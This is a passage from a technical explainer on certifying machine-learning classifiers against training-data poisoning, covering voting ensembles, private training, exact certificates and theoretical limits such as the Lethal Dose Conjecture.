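| Share of subsamples | 36.6% | 37.0% | 18.5% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Total variation distance with noise | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 | about 0.39 |

The weighted average of the distances is about 0.15, so a gap of more than 0.30 is enough. Without the noise, every distance after the first would be 1 and the average would be 0.63. The required gap would then be 1.27, which no vote can reach.

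Rose and Oprea get stronger certificates from hockey-stick divergences, which compare the probability of an event under P with β times its probability under Q, for different values of β. If these are known exactly for every β, they give the best certificate that the vote shares allow. In practice the method averages over groups of subsamples, as in the table. This amounts to assuming that the learner is given each example's position in the training set, and BagFlip's proof does the same. Real learners aren't given these positions, so they may be somewhat more robust than either certificate guarantees.

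The benefit of combining subsampling with noise is clearest in Rose and Oprea's backdoor experiment on ones and sevens, where certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 260 altered training images. This guarantee holds only if the attacker moves each image by at most 1 and doesn't change any labels. With subsamples of 100 images per base classifier, bagging alone could never certify against more than 89 modified images, or 0.7% of the training set, and it can't cover a trigger on the test image at all. Noise alone could cover about seven images.

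Label noise was less useful. When the attacker could change labels as well as images, adding label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. On the ones and sevens, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certified radius to 3.5% of the training set, compared with at most 2.3% for plain bagging with the same subsample size. With more classes, the damage to the labels outweighed the gain. Rose and Oprea say they don't yet understand how best to balance subsampling and noise. Their method also requires training thousands of models.

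### Radii from private training

A defender can also put the noise into the training algorithm. Differential privacy, a standard for algorithms that handle personal data, requires that adding or removing one person's record barely change the probability of any result. The same property limits the influence of a poisoned example.

In its simplest form, the guarantee is that changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. After r changes, the factor is at most e^(rε), a rule known as group privacy. Suppose ε = 0.1, 90% of training runs label x as A, and the other 10% give it other labels. After r changes, the other labels' combined share is at most 10% × e^(0.1r). This stays below 50% up to r = 16, so the most likely label is still A and the certified radius is at least 16.

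An early method by Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used differential privacy to certify a classifier's expected accuracy, without a guarantee for individual predictions. Jia and colleagues compared it with bagging on the ones and sevens. Against 50 poisoned examples, certified accuracy was 96.95% for bagging and zero for the method of Ma and colleagues. Adding noise to features and labels did no better, partly because its certificate counts changes to individual pixels and labels, so completely altering one image and its label counts as 785 changes.

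DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network privately. At each step, the algorithm picks a random batch, including each example with a small probability γ. It calculates how each example in the batch would change the network, shortens any change longer than a fixed limit, adds up the changes and adds Gaussian noise to the total. The limit stops a single example from having a large effect, and the noise masks small effects. The defender predicts the label that x gets most often over repeated training runs, and has to estimate that label from many trained models, as with bagging.

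Training takes thousands of steps, and each one gives the attacker some influence. Simple rules for adding up that influence exaggerate it and so produce small radii. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, from May 2026, tracks it more accurately with a privacy profile. The standard definition of differential privacy allows a small exception δ, so that

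(probability under D) ≤ e^ε × (probability under D′) + δ

for every event. An algorithm satisfies this for many pairs of ε and δ, since a larger ε permits a smaller δ. The privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest possible δ for each ε. It contains the same information as Rose and Oprea's hockey-stick divergences, with β = e^ε.

Each point on the profile gives a lower bound on the winner's share after the attack, e^(−ε) × (p₁ − δ(ε)), and the defender can choose the ε that maximizes this bound. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the combined share of all labels other than the runner-up. If the two bounds add up to more than 1, the winner is still ahead of the runner-up.

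Deep Partition Aggregation provides a simple check of the bounds. We can treat it as a procedure that picks one of k parts at random and trains on that part. If an attacker has changed R parts, δ(0) = R/k. The bounds become p₁ − R/k and 1 − p₂ − R/k, and their sum exceeds 1 if p₁ − p₂ > 2R/k. This condition is the vote-gap rule from the previous section.

For DP-SGD, a computer calculates the profile of a single step and combines it over all the steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave higher certified accuracy than older accounting based on Rényi divergences. Liu and colleagues had used the older accounting in 2023 to certify individual predictions, but *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* found an error in their group-privacy analysis. With the length limit set to 1, one poisoned example can shift the total for a batch by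 at most 1, but r poisoned examples in the same batch can shift it by up to r. Liu and colleagues allowed for the greater chance that a batch contains poison but kept the largest possible shift at 1, so their proof doesn't support the radii they calculated.

In the 2026 MNIST experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 3 and batches averaged 128 of the 60,000 images. With 100 poisoned examples, about 19% of batches contain at least one. The uncorrected analysis compares the noise of 3 with a shift of 1, but the shift could in principle be 100. A corrected version of the older accounting uses 100, which is sound but very pessimistic because it treats every affected batch as if it contained all 100 poisoned examples. The privacy-profile method weights each possible number of poisoned examples by its probability, and almost all affected batches contain only one or two.

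At these settings, each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ, about 1,400. The radius over T steps is therefore roughly σ/(γ√T) × Φ⁻¹(p₁) when the runner-up has all the remaining votes. Eight passes through MNIST take 3,750 steps, so a label that wins 99% of the training runs has a radius of about 53 added or removed examples. Training for four times as long would halve the radius, unless it also made the vote more one-sided.

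## How close a certified radius comes to the true one

A prediction with a certified radius of 50 may change after 51 well-chosen alterations to the training data, or it may survive 5,000. The base classifiers' votes are often not enough to determine which. Bringing the certified radius closer to the true one requires knowing how the classifiers respond when their training data changes.

### Sound, exact and black-box tight

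An exact certificate must be both sound and complete. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, call a procedure complete if it confirms a property whenever the property is true. Here the property is that a prediction stays the same up to some budget. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a procedure that declares every prediction safe at every budget is complete. The voting, resampling and noise methods in the last two sections are sound but incomplete.

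An incomplete certificate can be tighter for one model than for another, so the model with the larger certified radius isn't necessarily the harder one to poison (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*).

A certificate is black-box tight if no sound certificate could give a larger radius using only the votes of the base classifiers. This is a weaker standard than exactness, and the vote-gap rule for Deep Partition Aggregation meets it. Suppose the rule gives a radius of 40. As Mohgaonkar and colleagues explain, 41 of the classifiers that voted for the winner might each switch to the runner-up after a single label flip. Those 41 flips would change the prediction, and the votes alone are not enough to rule this out.

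### What the votes alone can prove

Jia and colleagues proved that their radius for bagging, r*, is also black-box tight. For any r above r*, there is a base learner whose vote shares fit the defender's bounds, and a training set with r poisoned examples, for which the original label loses or ties. The theorem has three conditions:

- The lower bound on the winner's share and the upper bound on the runner-up's share add up to at most 1.
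- The winner's lower bound plus (c − 1) times the runner-up's upper bound is at least 1, where c is the number of classes. Otherwise the other classes couldn't take up the remaining votes without exceeding the runner-up's bound.
- Both bounds are whole multiples of 1/n^k, the probability of drawing any one subsample, so the proof needs no rounding.

The majority-of-three learner from the previous section meets all three conditions and has a certified modification radius of 0 and a true radius of 1. Of its 9³ = 729 possible draws, 540 produce a vote for A and 189 produce a vote for B.

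The theorem implies that some other learner with the same votes does fail after one modification, and we can construct one. Of the 729 draws, 217 contain the first example on the list and 512 don't. The learner predicts A on all 217 and on 323 of the other 512, which makes 540 votes for A. It predicts B on the remaining 189 draws, and on any draw that contains an example not in the original data. The attacker then replaces the first example.

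| Base learner | Votes on clean data (A–B) | Votes after the worst single modification (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 540–189 | 425–304 |
| Constructed learner | 540–189 | 323–406 |

A defender who sees only the clean votes can't tell these learners apart, so a sound certificate has to give both a radius of 0, which is the true radius for the constructed learner.

The constructed learner votes for A whenever it sees one particular example, which is the one the attacker picks. A neural network trained on photographs is unlikely to behave like this, so its true radius is probably larger than r*, but the theorem doesn't show how much larger. In papers on resampling or noise, "tight" usually means only that some learner has a true radius equal to the certified one. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, for example,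 describes its guarantee for DP-SGD as provably tight and such guarantees as typically black-box.

### Whether bagging has a tighter radius

Chen and colleagues call their bagging radius tighter because they omit Jia and colleagues' two rounding terms. The omission makes a difference only when the third condition fails, so their claim doesn't contradict the theorem.

The rounding terms are negligible on real data but can matter on a tiny dataset. With nine examples and subsamples of one, 1/n^k is 1/9, and modifying r examples is safe if the gap between the bounds for A and B is more than 2r/9. If the estimated bounds are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, the gap without rounding is 0.30 and the radius is 1. With rounding, A's bound falls to 5/9 and B's rises to 4/9, so the gap shrinks to 1/9 and the radius is 0. This rounding is needlessly cautious if the base learner is deterministic, because A's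 true share must then be a multiple of 1/9, so a share of at least 0.65 is at least 6/9.

### What knowledge of the base classifiers adds

A defender who trained the base classifiers knows much more than their votes. Suppose a training set is split into five parts, and the classifiers trained on them vote four to one for label A over label B. From the votes alone, the defender can certify the prediction against only one label flip, since two flips might change two votes from A to B and give B a three-to-two majority.

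Now suppose the defender works out that turning the four A-voters to B would take 3, 5, 5 and 9 flips. B still needs two more votes, which take at least 3 + 5 = 8 flips, so the true radius is 7. The learner, the data and the votes are the same as before, so the increase in the certified radius from 1 to 7 comes entirely from the proof.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method EnsembleCert does this calculation for any number of parts and classes. It starts from a table that lists the smallest number of label flips that would make the classifier for part i vote for class c. The entry for a classifier's current vote is zero. For each rival class, EnsembleCert then solves an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers. The program assigns each classifier a final vote so that the rival beats every other class with the fewest total flips. The radius is one less than the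 smallest total across all rivals.

In the worst case, the time needed to solve the program directly grows exponentially with the number of parts times the number of classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues simplify it by requiring the rival to overtake only the original winner. This doesn't change the minimum amount of poisoning found over all rivals. A third class might finish ahead of both, but the same poisoning has then still changed the prediction, and the calculation for that third class will find an attack that needs no more poisoning.

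What remains is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag with the best combination of items under a weight limit. Suppose seven classifiers cast four votes for A, two for B and one for C, and ties go to A. To overtake A, B has to close a gap of two votes and gain one more, so A's lead must shrink by three. These are the cheapest changes available:

| Change | Label flips needed | Reduction in A's lead over B |
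|---|---|---|
| Part 1 switches from A to C | 2 | 1 |
| Part 1 switches from A to B | 6 | 2 |
| Part 2 switches from A to B | 7 | 2 |
| Part 7 switches from C to B | 4 | 1 |

Every other change takes at least nine flips. The attacker can use each part only once. Switching part 1 to C and part 2 to B takes 2 + 7 = 9 flips and reduces the lead by three, while switching parts 1 and 7 to B takes 10. Making C overtake A would take at least 11. The radius is therefore 8, whereas the vote count alone certifies a radius of 1. Dynamic programming solves the knapsack problem by building up the best combination one part at a time, and its running time grows with the square of the number of parts.

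### Exact costs from very wide networks

The quality of EnsembleCert's results depends on its table of costs, and these costs are difficult to find for a neural network. The network and its training have to be simple enough to analyze exactly, which they can be when the layers are extremely wide. As the width grows towards infinity, training behaves like a kernel method, a much simpler kind of learner that predicts by comparing the test input with each training example. The comparison uses the neural tangent kernel, a formula for how strongly training on one input affects the network's output on another.

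Sabanayagam and colleagues used this in LabelCert, which they describe as the first exact certificate for neural networks against any poisoning attack. A wide network trained with a suitable loss is equivalent to a support vector machine (SVM) that uses this kernel. The attacker chooses the labels and the SVM is then fitted to them, so one optimization problem sits inside another. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so a fixed list of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly. LabelCert replaces the inner problem with this list, then rewrites the remaining products of variables as linear constraints without approximation. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can take only the values 0 and 1.

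The exact certificate was tested on graph neural networks, which classify items in a network using the links between them. One task was to sort machine-learning papers, linked by citations, into two subjects, with ten labeled papers in each. When an attacker could flip one of the 20 labels (5%), certified accuracy was 79.1% for the graph neural network APPNP, 52.8% for another, GraphSAGE, and 22.7% for an ordinary network that ignored the citations. Because the certificate is exact, these differences are due to the models, not to looseness in the proofs. Some predictions survived three flips, but none survived four.

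An exact certificate doesn't make a classifier more robust, so a different classifier with a looser proof can still have higher certified accuracy. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) compared LabelCert with a method that partitions the labels. At a budget of 5%, certified accuracy was 68.7% for LabelCert and 66.5% for the partitioning method. At 10%, it was 32.6% for LabelCert and 36.2% for the partitioning method.

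LabelCert solves a program with three 0–1 variables for every labeled example, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred training examples. Their method, ScaLabelCert, avoids the program by changing how the SVM is trained. An SVM has a setting, C, that caps the weight of each training example. If C is small enough, every example reaches the cap whatever its label. This happens exactly when, for each training example, the absolute kernel values between it and all the training examples sum to at most 1/C.

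With equal weights, the prediction for x is a vote in which each training example counts in proportion to its kernel value with x. Suppose there are two classes and eight examples, which contribute 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1 to the current prediction, where a negative number is support for the other class. The total is 20. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so to change the prediction, the attacker has to flip labels whose contributions add up to more than 10. The two largest add up to 9 and the three largest to 13, so the attacker needs at least three flips and the true radius is 2. If all the kernel values were equal, the learner would be the majority learner from the nine-example case.

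Sorting the contributions takes very little time, even for 50,000 images. The same calculation works for kernel regression, which corresponds to training a wide network on a squared loss. The weights are harder to compute in that case because they depend on the similarities among all the training examples, but they still don't depend on the labels.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained infinitely wide networks on the same kind of learned image features that Levine and Feizi used. The table gives median radii over the correctly classified test images, for label flips with kernel regression. The ceiling is the largest radius that the vote count alone could certify.

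| Dataset | Parts | Ceiling from votes alone | Median with EnsembleCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 6 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 600 | 82 |

The rows with few parts show how loose a black-box tight certificate can be. A unanimous vote of ten classifiers proves a radius of 5, but half of the correct predictions on CIFAR-10 could withstand at least 219 label flips. With many parts, each classifier learns from only about 50 labels, and one flip is often enough to change its vote. Knowing how many flips each classifier can withstand then adds little or nothing to the certified radius.

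These results led Mohgaonkar and colleagues to question the usual advice to split the data into many parts. They also found that a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, a single wide network still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's ensembles could not certify any prediction beyond 500 flips.

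The case against splitting is weaker than it looks in the table, because it depends on the setting λ, which controls how strongly the regression smooths over individual labels. The figures use λ = 100 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST, both high for their datasets. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. Levine and Feizi's ordinary networks also had larger medians with many parts. From the votes alone, these were 392 flips for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 485 for MNIST with 1,200. Strong smoothing seems to suit classifiers with thousands of labels better than classifiers with 50. The results still show that a small ensemble can be far more robust than can be proved from its votes alone.

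EnsembleCert and ScaLabelCert also have narrower guarantees than the vote-gap rule, covering only label flips in these experiments. EnsembleCert could in principle handle altered images, but it would need to know the minimum number of altered images that changes each classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe finding these numbers efficiently as an open challenge. With more than two classes, it is also hard to compute exactly how many label flips are needed to turn a classifier to a particular class. For multi-class ensembles, they therefore calculate a lower and an upper bound on each number. The resulting bounds on the radius nearly coincided in their plots. For a single model, the radius can still be exact.

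The larger limitation is that the radius is exact only for an infinitely wide network, which nobody can train. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from that of the kernel method by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The value of ln(w)/√w is about 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million. A prediction that withstands poisoning by only a small margin in the kernel calculation might therefore change in a real network.

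### Following ordinary training step by step

Most networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which certifies this process without using an ensemble or assuming an infinitely wide network. At every step, it keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and the range between them includes every value that any allowed poisoning could produce.

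After the last step, these intervals form a box that contains every network the attacker could have created. The defender then checks the predictions of all the networks in the box. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed poisoning can change the prediction. The certificate is sound because

(worst result over all poisoned datasets) ≤ (worst result over all parameters in the box).

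The method can cover altered, deleted or replaced examples. As in DP-SGD, the trainer can clip each example's gradient to a fixed limit.

The certificate is incomplete because the box usually contains networks that no poisoned dataset could produce. For example, suppose a learner with one parameter estimates an average temperature. It starts at 0 and moves halfway to the average of its training data at each of four steps. The clean average is 20, and each altered example can shift that average by at most 1. The learner predicts "warm" if its final estimate is at least 16. The table shows the range of estimates that an attacker can produce by altering one example, and the range that simple interval arithmetic gives.

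| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable estimates | 9.5–10.5 | 14.3–15.8 | 16.6–18.4 | 17.8–19.7 |
| Interval bounds | 9.5–10.5 | 13.8–16.3 | 15.1–19.9 | 14.7–22.8 |

To find the lowest estimate after a step, interval arithmetic adds the smallest possible adjustment to the lowest previous estimate. But the adjustment is smallest when the previous estimate is high and has little distance left to cover. No training run can have a low and a high estimate at once, so the interval is too wide, and the error grows with each step. By the fourth step the interval's lower end is below 16, which gives a certified radius of 0. Each altered example actually lowers the final estimate, 18.75, by at most 0.94. Two altered examples can't bring it below 16 but three can, so the true radius is 2.

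Sosnin and colleagues describe two more precise alternatives to intervals. Polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, can represent relationships between parameters, but they require solving a set of convex optimization problems at every step. Mixed-integer constraints are even more precise but much slower to solve.

*MIBP-Cert* (2024) is more precise because it finds exact limits for the parameters with a mixed-integer bilinear program, which allows products of two variables. This improved certified accuracy, especially against larger changes to the data. In the temperature example, solving each step exactly would give the reachable range. But a network has many parameters, and exact limits on each one still leave a box that includes combinations of values that training could not produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* therefore classes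 both Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-Cert as sound but incomplete.

Bounding the parameters one step at a time can also discard information about which examples the attacker chose. If the budget is one example, a real attacker has to choose it once for the whole training run. A bound computed only from the range of the parameters after the first batch must allow for one poisoned example in that batch and a different one in the next.

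These losses can be severe. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that Abstract Gradient Training can stop giving useful bounds after only a few steps, especially with many classes. They compared it with ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10 by training a single linear layer on learned image features for two passes through the data. ScaLabelCert had higher certified accuracy at every clipping limit they tried, although it certified a slightly different model. Loose bounds can still be useful inside an ensemble. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues used Abstract Gradient Training to estimate EnsembleCert's costs for finite-width linear classifiers, certified accuracy was substantially higher than with the vote count.

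### One program for the whole of training

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, avoids losing precision between training steps by describing all of training in a single mathematical program. Each training example has a 0–1 variable for whether the attacker altered it, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the attacker's budget. Other constraints describe every prediction, gradient and parameter update during training, as well as the final model's predictions on the test data. A solver then searches for the poisoned dataset that does the most damage, such as causing the most test errors.

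The solver bounds the radius from above and below. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is an actual poisoned dataset, so it gives an attack and an upper bound. To get a lower bound, the solver relaxes the constraints, for instance by letting the attacker alter half an example. The relaxed attacker is at least as powerful as the real one, so if it fails, the prediction is safe.

In the nine-example case, A leads B by six to three, and each label flip reduces the lead by two. With a budget of one flip, even an attacker who can make fractional flips can't reduce the lead below one, so the radius is at least 1. Flipping two of the As changes the prediction, so the radius is also at most 1, and therefore exactly 1.

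There is usually a gap between the bounds at first. The solver then picks a variable, such as whether the attacker altered the seventh example, and splits the problem into a yes case and a no case. Each case has a tighter relaxation than the original problem. The solver can discard a case once its relaxation rules out any attack more damaging than the best one found so far. The result is exact when no cases remain. If time runs out first, the relaxation still provides a sound certificate.

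Better attacks and better relaxations speed up different parts of the proof. In an experiment with 80 examples from the Iris dataset of flower measurements, the attacker could replace eight with arbitrary points. Tightening the constraints improved the certificate quickly but hardly helped the solver find better attacks. An added search, which retrained the model on many candidate datasets, found strong attacks quickly, which greatly reduced the time needed to prove that the best one was optimal.

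So far the method works only on very small problems. All the experiments used linear models with a time limit of one hour. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with two classes and 100 training points, the solver proved it had found the worst label-flipping attack only for budgets below six flips. The earlier incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting tested, which the paper attributes to its datasets being smaller than those in earlier work.

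There are about 79 million ways to flip up to five of 100 labels. A linear model this small trains so quickly that a computer could plausibly try them all, and the paper's search settles some cases with budgets of up to four flips this way. The program has a clearer advantage when the attacker can also move the training points, because there are then infinitely many possible datasets and no computer could retrain on each one.

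## How large a radius any learner could have

Tighter proofs can raise a certified radius only as far as the true radius. A better learner can have a larger true radius, but this too is limited, because with enough tampering no learner can reliably infer the right answer from the training data.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that no learner can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples and stay accurate on a test input x. Here N is the size of the training set, and n is the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can reliably get x right. If the best learner needs 1,000 clean images to recognize a particular cat, then with 50,000 training images the conjectured limit is on the order of 50 poisoned ones.

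More precisely, n is the smallest sample size at which some learner gives x the right label with probability τ, a fixed level such as 90%. The conjecture is that for every learner and every training set size N, some attack reduces that probability to that of blind guessing or lower, while changing on average at most a constant times N/n examples. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples. The intuition is that if one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

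The conjecture covers only "plausible" learners, a condition that excludes learners that ignore their training data and so have an unlimited radius. The exact requirement depends on the task. In one case, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set must also swap the learner's predictions.

Wang and colleagues analyze a task that learners can solve only by memorization. Suppose there are 100 equally common inputs whose labels, A or B, are unrelated to one another. A learner that has seen an input x knows its label, and one that hasn't can only guess. A learner needs n = 161 clean examples to be right 90% of the time, so with a training set of N = 10,000, N/n is about 62. The training set contains about 100 copies of x, and deleting them all leaves every plausible learner guessing x's label. The radius can therefore be at most about 100 deletions, which agrees with the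 conjecture up to a small constant.

At the other extreme, the learner can already sort the inputs perfectly into groups and only has to learn each group's label. With ten classes, it needs on the order of ten examples. An attacker can make the learner confuse two classes by swapping their labels throughout the data, which alters a fifth of the examples.

By a similar argument, one earlier result was close to the largest possible. Levine and Feizi certified 5,952 label flips on MNIST's ones and sevens, out of 13,007 labels, and no learner that treats the two labels alike can have a radius above 6,503. Suppose an attacker splits the labels into groups of 6,503 and 6,504. Flipping the first group produces the same training set as flipping the second, except that every label is reversed. The learner must therefore give x opposite predictions in the two cases. One of these differs from its original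 prediction, so 6,504 flips or fewer are enough to change it.

### Making one task look like another

The general argument for the conjecture uses two tasks with different right answers for x. Suppose x is an ambiguous image, and annotators label 51% of its copies A and 49% B, so the right answer is A. In a second task the percentages are reversed, so the right answer is B. An attacker can relabel 2% of the copies in the first task so that the data look exactly like honest data from the second. A learner that still answers A would also answer A on the second task, where that is wrong.

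Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about such pairs. Let δ be the total variation distance between the tasks, which is 0.02 here. An attacker can make the first task's data indistinguishable from the second's by replacing δN examples on average. To tell the tasks apart with fixed confidence, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples.

But a learner may need far more than 1/δ examples, and then the attack needs more than N/n changes. For the ambiguous image, 1/δ is 50, but a majority vote needs about 4,100 labels to be right 90% of the time. With a million labels, N/n is about 240. The majority label leads by about 20,000 over the whole million, so the vote typically survives almost 10,000 flips, about 40 times N/n. If the labels split 50.1% to 49.9%, the ratio rises to about 400. No fixed constant covers all such cases, so the conjecture can't hold as written for tasks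 with noisy labels.

The same problem affects the third case that Wang and colleagues present as proved, in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around an unknown centre. Let K be the number of classes, and let Δ measure how much closer x is to the nearest centre than to the second nearest. They show that a learner needs at least on the order of K/Δ examples, and that poisoning a share of about Δ/K of the data can defeat it. But when x is almost equally far from both centres, the number of examples needed is closer to K/Δ². The attack is valid and limits every plausible learner, but the limit can be much higher than N/n.

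### How many parts to use

If the conjecture holds for a task, Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of the best possible radius. The defender splits the data into N/n parts, so each base classifier has the n examples it needs. If the winning class leads by a fraction g of the votes, the radius is about g/2 × N/n. In the memorization task, 62 parts of 161 examples produce an average vote of 56 to 6 and a radius of about 25. No method could survive more than about 100 deletions, so voting is within a factor of four of the limit. Wang and colleagues make the same argument for Finite Aggregation.

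The defender can also split the data into more, smaller parts. This raises the limit on the radius, which is half the number of parts, but gives each classifier less data to learn from. The table shows the effect in the memorization task, with 10,000 examples and 100 copies of x.

| Parts | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per part | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Ceiling on the radius | 5 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
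| Average number of parts with a copy of x | 10 | 63 | 96 | 100 |
| Half the average vote gap | 5 | 32 | 48 | 50 |
| Chance that the ensemble gets x wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.1% | 16% |

Increasing the number of parts from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the ceiling by ten but hardly changes the average gap. Almost all the additional votes are guesses, and at 10,000 parts they outvote the informed classifiers about one time in six. Real networks can do worse, because a network with too little data may favour a wrong class instead of guessing evenly. That helps explain why Levine and Feizi's median radius on CIFAR-10 fell from 9 to 5 when the number of parts rose from 50 to 250.

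Gaining more from extra parts requires a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues used AutoAugment, which automatically alters images to give a network more varied training examples. Their networks matched the old accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and with a quarter to a third as much on the traffic signs. They increased the number of parts accordingly, and the attack size tolerated at a similar certified accuracy roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. They credit the image alterations, but they also trained for three to five times as many passes, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, so some of the gain may have come from those changes.

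Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent exception, a nearest-neighbour defence that tolerated far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. It compared images by the directions of their edges, a hand-designed measure that requires no training. Deep Partition Aggregation became about as robust when they used a similar nearest-neighbour rule for its base classifiers.

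### Too few labels to divide

Data efficiency matters most when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* used 843 labels to sort the papers in Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 research papers, into seven subjects. A single graph neural network was about 79% accurate. Dividing the labels into 80 parts and training a classifier on each gave an ensemble with close to 40% accuracy. With 100 parts, accuracy was just over 20%, not far above the one in seven expected from guessing. Each classifier then had about eight labels, and the training procedure set half of them aside to decide which version of the network to keep.

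The remedy was to create more labels within each part. The first step spread each known label along the citation links, on the assumption that papers usually cite others on the same subject. The 50 most confident guesses for each subject became additional training labels. A network trained on these then made its own predictions, and the most confident ones became labels too. This restored accuracy to roughly 70% to 80%, mostly in experiments with 80 parts.

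The certificate is still valid because each part's new labels depend only on that part's original labels, so one flipped label affects only one vote. The certificate assumes that the attacker does not change the papers or links. Spreading labels helps only if linked papers tend to share a subject. In tests on artificial networks, it began to help when about 60% of links joined members of the same class.

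To defend against attacks on the links, the same study divided the links among the parts. Beyond about 30 parts, the plain ensemble was less accurate than a network that ignored the links. That network has an unlimited radius against link tampering, so a less accurate ensemble has no advantage over it against such attacks. Adding predicted links to each part made the ensemble useful again, even with 800 parts.

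### Limits for flat boundaries

Gao and colleagues asked how the tolerable budget b grows with the training set size N if a learner must succeed on every task of a given type. If b grows more slowly than N, partition voting with about √(bN) parts is enough for any type of task that is learnable without an attack. For example, with a million examples and a budget of 100, the defender would make 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the attacker could reach only 1% of the parts. As N grows, the parts get larger and the attacker can reach a smaller share of them.

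If the attacker can alter a fixed fraction of the data, however small, this guarantee is impossible even for classifiers with a flat boundary. In Gao and colleagues' proof, the inputs lie on two horizontal circles, one above the other, with positive points on the upper circle and negative points on the lower one. To target x, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around x and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane then separates the labels perfectly, with x on the wrong side. The poisoned data looks like clean data from another flat-boundary task, so a learner that can learn every such task will misclassify x once it has enough data. This works for almost any x, even if the attacker can flip only 0.1% of the labels.

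This attack would barely affect a vote among models each trained on a separate part of 20 examples, since only about one part in 50 would contain a flipped label. But a genuine exception of the same size would also barely affect the vote, so the learner would miss it. A learner that can pick up a real pattern in 0.1% of the data can also pick up a fake one, so being able to learn rare patterns leaves it open to some poisoning.

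Gao and colleagues also studied inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with a flat boundary through the centre. When d is large, almost the whole surface is close to the boundary, and the angle between a typical input and the boundary is about 1/√d radians. To change the prediction for an input at angle θ, the attacker picks a boundary tilted by 2θ and flips every label between the old boundary and the new one, which is a share 2θ/π of the data. For a typical input, the attacker must flip about 6.4% of the labels when d = 100 and 0.64% when d = 10,000.

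They also give a matching certificate for the learner that chooses the flat boundary with the fewest training errors. Any boundary that misclassifies x must disagree with the true one on at least θ/π of the inputs. Altering one example can add at most one training error to the true boundary and remove at most one from a boundary that misclassifies x, so the attacker must alter at least half that share, θ/2π. With enough data to make sampling error negligible, this is about 0.16% of the examples for a typical input when d = 10,000.

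Under the formal theorems, 20N/√d label flips can fool the learner on at least 99% of inputs, while N/(502√d) altered examples are too few to change more than 1% of its predictions. These budgets differ by a factor of about 10,000, so the theorems establish how the limit changes with d but bound its size only loosely. The attack also assumes that the learner must output a single flat boundary, and a vote among several boundaries generally doesn't produce one.

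### Attacks that need only correct labels

Some attacks work against every deterministic learner, whatever the task. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, begin with the chance, ε, that the learner gets x wrong after training on a random clean dataset. They prove that an attacker who sees the whole training set can make the error certain by replacing on average at most

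√(N × ln(1/ε))

examples. All the replacements have correct labels, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the attack. If the attacker has a fixed budget and accepts a probability γ of failure, the formula becomes √(N × ln(1/(εγ))). With 50,000 examples and ε and γ both at 1%, the budget is about 680, or 1.4% of the data.

The proof uses concentration of measure, the tendency of large random samples to lie close to any set of outcomes that isn't extremely unlikely. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the chance of 5,200 or more heads is about 1 in 30,000. But a typical sequence has about 5,000 heads, so changing about 200 tails to heads produces one with at least 5,200. Similarly, if even a small share of possible training sets lead the learner to misclassify x, most other training sets are only a few replacements away from one of them.

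For a fixed ε, this limit grows with √N, whereas the radius of partition voting can grow in proportion to N. The two results are compatible because ε can shrink as the training set grows. If ε = e^(−aN) for some constant a, then ln(1/ε) = aN, and the limit becomes √a × N, which is also proportional to N.

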